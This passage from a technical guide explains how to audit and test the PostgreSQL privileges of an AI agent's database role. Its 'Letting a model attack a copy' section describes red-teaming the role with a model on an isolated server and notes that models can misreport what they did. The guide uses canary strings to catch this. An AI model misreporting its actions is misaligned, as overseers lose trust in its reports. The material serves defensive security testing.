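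Two other ways of listing function privileges can hide functions that the role can execute. One is to filter the view routine_privileges for shop_agent. The view has a row for each combination of function, grantor and grantee, according to Postgres Pro's *routine_privileges*, so the filter returns only the three functions granted to shop_agent, even if PUBLIC can execute a hundred more. The other is to read the access lists directly from the catalog. If nobody has granted or revoked privileges on a function, its list is empty. This looks as if no one may call the function, but the built-in default applies, and PUBLIC has EXECUTE.

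A few more rights decide whether the agent can create things or log in elsewhere:

```sql
SELECT has_database_privilege('shop_agent', 'shopdb',
                              'CREATE, TEMPORARY');        -- false
SELECT nspname FROM pg_namespace
WHERE has_schema_privilege('shop_agent', oid, 'CREATE');   -- no rows
SELECT datname FROM pg_database
WHERE datallowconn
  AND has_database_privilege('shop_agent', oid, 'CONNECT'); -- shopdb
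SELECT lanname FROM pg_language
WHERE has_language_privilege('shop_agent', oid, 'USAGE');   -- sql
```

The last two results assume that the administrator also took the optional steps of revoking PUBLIC's access to the other databases and to the PL/pgSQL language. The list may also include the languages "internal" and "c", depending on how the server treats untrusted languages. These matter only if the role can create functions.

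That leaves about three thousand built-in functions, too many to review individually. The administrator can save a list of those that shop_agent may execute and review the ones with effects outside the query. After each upgrade, the administrator can make a new list and check only where it differs from the saved one.

Default privileges are easiest to test by creating a function and seeing who may call it:

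```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL ROLE shop_admin;
CREATE FUNCTION shop.audit_probe() RETURNS int LANGUAGE sql RETURN 1;
SELECT has_function_privilege('shop_agent', 'shop.audit_probe()',
                              'EXECUTE');                  -- false
ROLLBACK;
```

The rollback removes the function. The administrator should repeat the test for every role that creates functions. For the programmer maria, who creates functions under a personal login, the answer would be true.

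### Testing by refusal

The queries above calculate what PostgreSQL should allow, so they would not have detected its failure to check EXECUTE on some cast functions, a flaw that Help Net Security lists among November's fixes. The second half of the audit therefore consists of logging in as shop_agent and attempting operations that the role should not be able to perform.

| Class of action | Harmless attempt |
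|---|---|
| Read a table | `SELECT 1 FROM shop.payment_tokens WHERE false` |
| Change a table | `DELETE FROM shop.orders WHERE false` |
| Call a function without a grant | `SELECT agent_api.issue_refund(-1)` |
| Create a table | `CREATE TABLE public.probe ()` |
| Create a temporary table | `CREATE TEMPORARY TABLE probe ()` |
| Create a function | `CREATE FUNCTION agent_api.probe() RETURNS int LANGUAGE sql RETURN 1` |
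| Switch to another role | `SET ROLE shop_api` |
| Run an anonymous code block | `DO 'BEGIN END'` |
| Read a file on the server | `SELECT pg_read_file('PG_VERSION')` |

Each attempt does little or no damage if it succeeds. PostgreSQL checks the delete permission before it looks for rows, so a DELETE that matches no rows tests the permission as well as one that empties the table.

Every statement in the table should fail with the error code 42501, which means insufficient privilege. A test that accepts any error is almost worthless. If someone renames payment_tokens, the first attempt fails because the table doesn't exist, and a careless test passes. The same happens when several attempts share one transaction, because after the first error PostgreSQL rejects everything until the transaction ends. This Python function, which uses the psycopg library, avoids both problems:

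```python
def refused(conn, sql):
    try:
        with conn.transaction(force_rollback=True):
            conn.execute(sql)
    except psycopg.Error as error:
        return error.sqlstate == "42501"
    return False
```

The tester has to log in with the connector's own credentials. If a superuser logs in and switches to shop_agent instead, a test of SET ROLE will give the wrong result, because PostgreSQL checks permission for that command against the role that logged in.

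GRANT needs a different test because it can fail without raising an error. If shop_agent tries to grant PUBLIC its own right to call get_order_status, PostgreSQL only warns that it granted nothing, because the role has a privilege on the function but no right to pass it on. The test should run the command and then check that PUBLIC's privileges have not changed.

The three permitted calls belong in the test too. A role that had lost all its grants would otherwise get a perfect score.

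### Planting a wrong grant

An audit that has never found anything may not work. The administrator can test the audit by making mistakes on purpose, one at a time, and running all the checks after each. The third mistake below requires version 16 or later. The check in the last column compares each function's source code with an approved copy.

| Planted mistake | Privilege queries | Refusal tests | Source comparison |
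|---|---|---|---|
| PUBLIC gets SELECT on the customers table | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| PUBLIC gets EXECUTE on issue_refund | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| shop_agent joins shop_api without inheriting its privileges | Caught, by the membership query | Caught | Missed |
| list_open_tickets also returns closed tickets | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The refusal tests miss the first mistake because the agent still lacks USAGE on the shop schema, so its query fails with the same error code as before. The agent cannot read the table yet, but one more grant would allow it to. The refusal tests catch the second mistake only because someone thought to include issue_refund. The privilege query finds any function, including one nobody on the team remembers.

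These experiments need a separate server. Roles and their memberships apply to the whole PostgreSQL server, so if the test and live databases shared one, making shop_agent a member of shop_api for a test would also change the live role. The copy must also include the permissions. An ordinary dump of one database contains no roles, and it omits the database's own grants unless the administrator chooses the option to recreate the database. If those grants are missing, PUBLIC can create temporary tables on the copy but not on the live database.

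### When to repeat the checks

The privilege queries add only a probe function, which the rollback removes, so they can run on the live server every night. The refusal tests can run on a copy whenever a programmer proposes a change to the database's structure.

New extensions are a common source of unintended permissions. The shop's default privileges cover functions that shop_api and shop_admin create, but a superuser usually installs extensions, so PUBLIC can execute the new functions. The function query lists them on its next run.

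Upgrades can change what an existing grant means. In version 19, the built-in groups pg_read_all_data and pg_write_all_data also cover large objects, according to PostgreSQL (2026). A sales-report agent in the first group would gain access to any scanned contracts that the shop stores as large objects, without any new grant. Upgrades can also tighten restrictions. Version 19 stops read-only transactions from modifying rows on another server through postgres_fdw, an extension that connects PostgreSQL databases.

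Sessions that were already open can behave differently from new ones. PostgreSQL checks the right to connect only at login, so revoking it does not end a session. A session that created a temporary table before the administrator revoked TEMPORARY can go on using that table, and stale row-security rules have survived in saved query plans. To test for such differences:

1. Log in as shop_agent before the change, call each permitted function and leave the connection open.
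2. Make the change.
3. Run the refusal tests on the old connection and on a new one.

If the results differ, the change should include closing the role's connections. Closing them every time is simpler, but it briefly interrupts customers who are talking to the agent.

### Reading the functions

The fourth planted mistake involved no grant at all, so only the source code shows it. This query prints the code, along with the owner, for comparison with the approved version:

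```sql
SELECT p.proowner::regrole, pg_get_functiondef(p.oid)
FROM pg_proc AS p
WHERE p.pronamespace = 'agent_api'::regnamespace;
```

The comparison establishes that the function has stayed the same, but someone still has to decide whether the approved version was safe. That person needs to know which tables and functions the code uses. PostgreSQL records this for bodies between BEGIN ATOMIC and END:

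```sql
SELECT pg_describe_object(refclassid, refobjid, refobjsubid)
FROM pg_depend
WHERE classid = 'pg_proc'::regclass AND objid =
  'agent_api.add_ticket_reply(bigint,text)'::regprocedure;
```

The result lists the columns of the tickets table that the function reads or changes, plus the schema that contains the function. If payment_tokens appeared there, the reviewer would know that something was wrong. For a function whose body is a text string, PostgreSQL doesn't record which tables the function uses, so the reviewer has to read the body to find them.

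The list also leaves out triggers. The reviewer should find the triggers on every table that the agent's functions change and read their code too, because a trigger function with definer's rights may have much wider privileges than shop_api.

The next step is to test the functions' arguments. Passing the search term as an ordinary value protects the earlier ticket search from SQL injection, but an empty term or a percent sign, which ILIKE treats as "any text", still matches every ticket in the shop. No grant test or injection test would reveal this. A reviewer can find such cases by calling each function with missing, negative, empty and very long values and checking how many rows come back. A minimum term length and a limit on the number of results would help here, although customers' words would remain searchable.

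### Letting a model attack a copy

A reviewer may overlook a combination of permitted steps that an attacker would find. The shop can give a capable model the shop_agent password on a separate server with invented data, and ask it to access the payment tokens, change an order or stop the service. The model should have raw SQL access even if the live agent has only fixed calls, so that the role is tested without the connector's protection. The test server should have no route to live systems and hold no other passwords.

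Software should check the outcome of each test, since models can misreport what they have done. The administrator puts a unique random string in each protected field. If one of these strings appears in anything the model received from the database, the restriction has failed. To detect changes, the software compares the tables before and after the test.

AI systems have found flaws in this kind of code. AISLE, a company whose AI system searches software for vulnerabilities, reported eight in MySQL, MariaDB and PostgreSQL. One of them, in MariaDB's privilege check for stored routines, could show a routine's definition to a user who was not authorized to see it.

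A failed attack is weaker evidence. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, since a 1% chance would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. But attempts by one model resemble each other, so they are far from independent, and a real attacker may use a better model or know of an unpublished flaw. The administrator can also test the model by adding a faulty function on purpose. If the model can't find it, its failure against the real setup is very weak evidence that the role is restricted.

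### Comparing the log with the list

Testing covers the attempts that somebody thought of, while a log records what actually arrives. This command makes PostgreSQL log every statement from the role, and the agent cannot turn it off because the setting requires a superuser:

```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET log_statement = 'all';
```

With fixed calls, the log should contain only three statements, with placeholders for the values, and a few that the connector's database library sends by itself, such as BEGIN and COMMIT. Any other statement means the connector has a flaw or someone else is using the password.

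Raw SQL has no complete list of acceptable statements, so refusals are the most useful log entries. STIG Viewer's *V-206613* (2026), a rule from a guide to database security requirements, calls for a record of both failed and successful attempts to reach security data. PostgreSQL logs statements that cause errors by default. A permission error from shop_agent may come from an attack, a model that guessed a table name, or a grant that someone removed by accident, and all three are worth investigating.

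One log entry can represent many function calls, because a single statement can look up every order number from 1 to 10,000. If the administrator sets track_functions to "all", PostgreSQL also counts how often each function runs, and a count far above the number of log entries reveals such statements. The log also needs protection, since it contains the text of every reply.

### Can anyone decide whether a right will leak?

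The audit examines the role's current rights. It is harder to determine whether some sequence of permitted commands could give the agent a right it doesn't have now. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

The model represents a system as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell contains the subject's rights to that object, such as "read" or "own". The system has a fixed set of commands. A command may require certain rights to be present before it performs a series of simple operations: entering a right in a cell, deleting one, or creating or destroying a subject or object. A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. The starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands causes such a leak.

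The proof uses only rights to build a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that moves along the tape and changes symbols according to the machine's current state.

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts them in order.
2. A subject's right to itself represents the symbol in its cell. The subject under the head has a further right that represents the machine's state.
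3. Every move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones.
4. When the head passes the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

The machine reaches its final state exactly when a command leaks the right that represents that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every system could therefore decide whether any given program will finish, which Turing showed is impossible.

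Step 4 needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. If no command can create anything, the matrix has a fixed size and finitely many possible states, so an algorithm can in principle check them all, though this may be impractical. With 10 subjects, 50 objects and 5 rights, the matrix has 2,500 yes-or-no entries and thus 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The problem is much easier if every command performs only one operation. In a system of the same size, the shortest route to a leak would then take at most about 2,800 commands, but Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are not very realistic. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a more useful exception from the same year, a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in which the time needed to decide safety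 grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The role shop_agent avoids the difficulty because almost nothing it can do changes the matrix. It cannot create tables or functions, switch roles or pass on its privileges. Its three functions run with the rights of shop_api, but they contain two SELECT statements and one UPDATE, none of which grants rights. An agent with raw SQL can change the matrix by creating large objects and granting rights to them, but these rights apply only to the new objects, and no command uses them as a condition for access to the shop's tables. The agent therefore cannot change its rights to those tables, however many statements it sends, so auditing them only requires a lookup.

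This argument leaves out the administrators, who can grant the agent anything. Harrison and colleagues recommend the same step, removing reliable subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak. The conclusion holds only until an administrator changes something, so the nightly audit is necessary. It would also fail if someone gave the agent a function that creates objects or runs GRANT.

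Their "leak" concerns rights, so the theory doesn't cover copying one customer's ticket into another's, which changes no rights. It also doesn't show what a complicated function will do. The shop's functions are single SQL statements that a person can read in a minute, but for a long PL/pgSQL program with loops, no general method can determine whether some argument will make it return a protected value.

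### Testing the engine's own checks

The matrix argument depends on the database enforcing the matrix. Peng, Fu and Wu tested this automatically with a program called Beacon. If a database's catalogs hide an object from a user, the user should not be able to access it in any other way. Beacon looks for SQL operations that succeed on hidden objects.

It found 39 previously unknown flaws in eight database systems, including MySQL and MariaDB, and the vendors confirmed all of them. Nineteen let a user gain extra privileges and twenty disclosed information. Seven had been there for more than six years, one of them for thirteen, so conventional testing had evidently been missing this type of flaw.

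The method does not carry over directly to PostgreSQL, where any role can read most of the catalogs, but the privilege-inquiry functions could replace them. A program could generate thousands of statements, run each as shop_agent, and report any that used an object for which the inquiry function had returned false. The shop's privilege queries and refusal tests do this on a tiny scale.

### Checking queries against a written policy

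Grants cannot express a rule such as "customers may see their own orders", and the checks so far rely on a person to notice if a function breaks it. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Blockaid*, describe a program that sits between an application and its database and checks each query against such rules. The administrator writes the policy as a set of views that define what the current user may know. For the shop, one of them could be:

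```sql
SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?MyUserId
```

Blockaid allows a query only if these views, together with the answers to earlier queries in the same request, fully determine its result. If two possible databases agree on the views and the earlier answers but would give different results for the new query, the query might reveal something the user isn't allowed to know, so Blockaid blocks it.

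Suppose customer 7 is logged in and the application queries the status of order 1042. Blockaid blocks the query because the order may belong to someone else. If the application first runs a query that shows order 1042 belongs to customer 7, Blockaid allows the status query, since the view now determines the result.

No algorithm can decide this condition for all queries, even if only fairly simple queries are allowed. Blockaid gives the problem to several automated theorem provers at once and blocks the query if none finishes within five seconds. This errs on the safe side, though it never blocked a legitimate query in tests on a social network, a web shop and a course-management site. Blockaid saves each decision in a general form, so the same query for another customer needs no new proof. With saved decisions, the typical page took 2 to 12% longer to load. Without them, an order page in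 the web shop took 39 seconds instead of less than a fifth of a second.

Those figures apply to a connector with fixed calls, whose queries always have the same form. An agent that writes its own SQL would keep producing new forms and often have to wait for a proof. Blockaid also checks only what an application reads, so it would not stop an agent from writing a harmful reply to a ticket. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* criticises earlier research for also covering only reads, since real attackers can change the data and the policy too.

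The policy itself can be wrong. One of Blockaid's developers took about a month to write one for the web shop, mostly because they had to work out what the application was supposed to allow. Writing the policy for the course site also uncovered two faulty checks. One of them let students use an assignment's page to download its handout before the handout was released.

*Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (Zhang, Bali and colleagues, 2024) describes Ote, a program meant to reduce this work by deriving the policy from the application's code. Ote runs the code repeatedly with different inputs, records which conditions lead to which queries, and condenses the results into views for a person to review. On three applications, this took at most five hours and produced 24 to 144 views.

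The researchers compared the results with policies they had written by hand and found errors in their own policy for the course site. It let course assistants read five types of record in disabled courses, where only instructors should have had access. It was also too strict in other places and would have blocked legitimate requests.

They also noticed that no extracted view mentioned exams, although the site was supposed to stop students from downloading their earlier exam submissions. The check was still in the code and looked correct. But years earlier, while adapting the site for Blockaid, the researchers had entered a column's name as `exam?` instead of `exam` in a setting elsewhere, so the check had treated exams as ordinary assignments ever since.

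Ote cannot review the shop's functions, because it works only with applications written in Ruby on Rails, a web framework, and it can also miss queries. But a programmer can apply the idea by hand. Someone who did not write get_order_status reads its code and writes one sentence saying whose orders it returns. For the original version, the sentence would say that it returns any customer's orders, which the shop may not have intended. It is better to write this sentence before seeing the official description, because the researchers warn that reviewers may accept a plausible policy without examining it closely.
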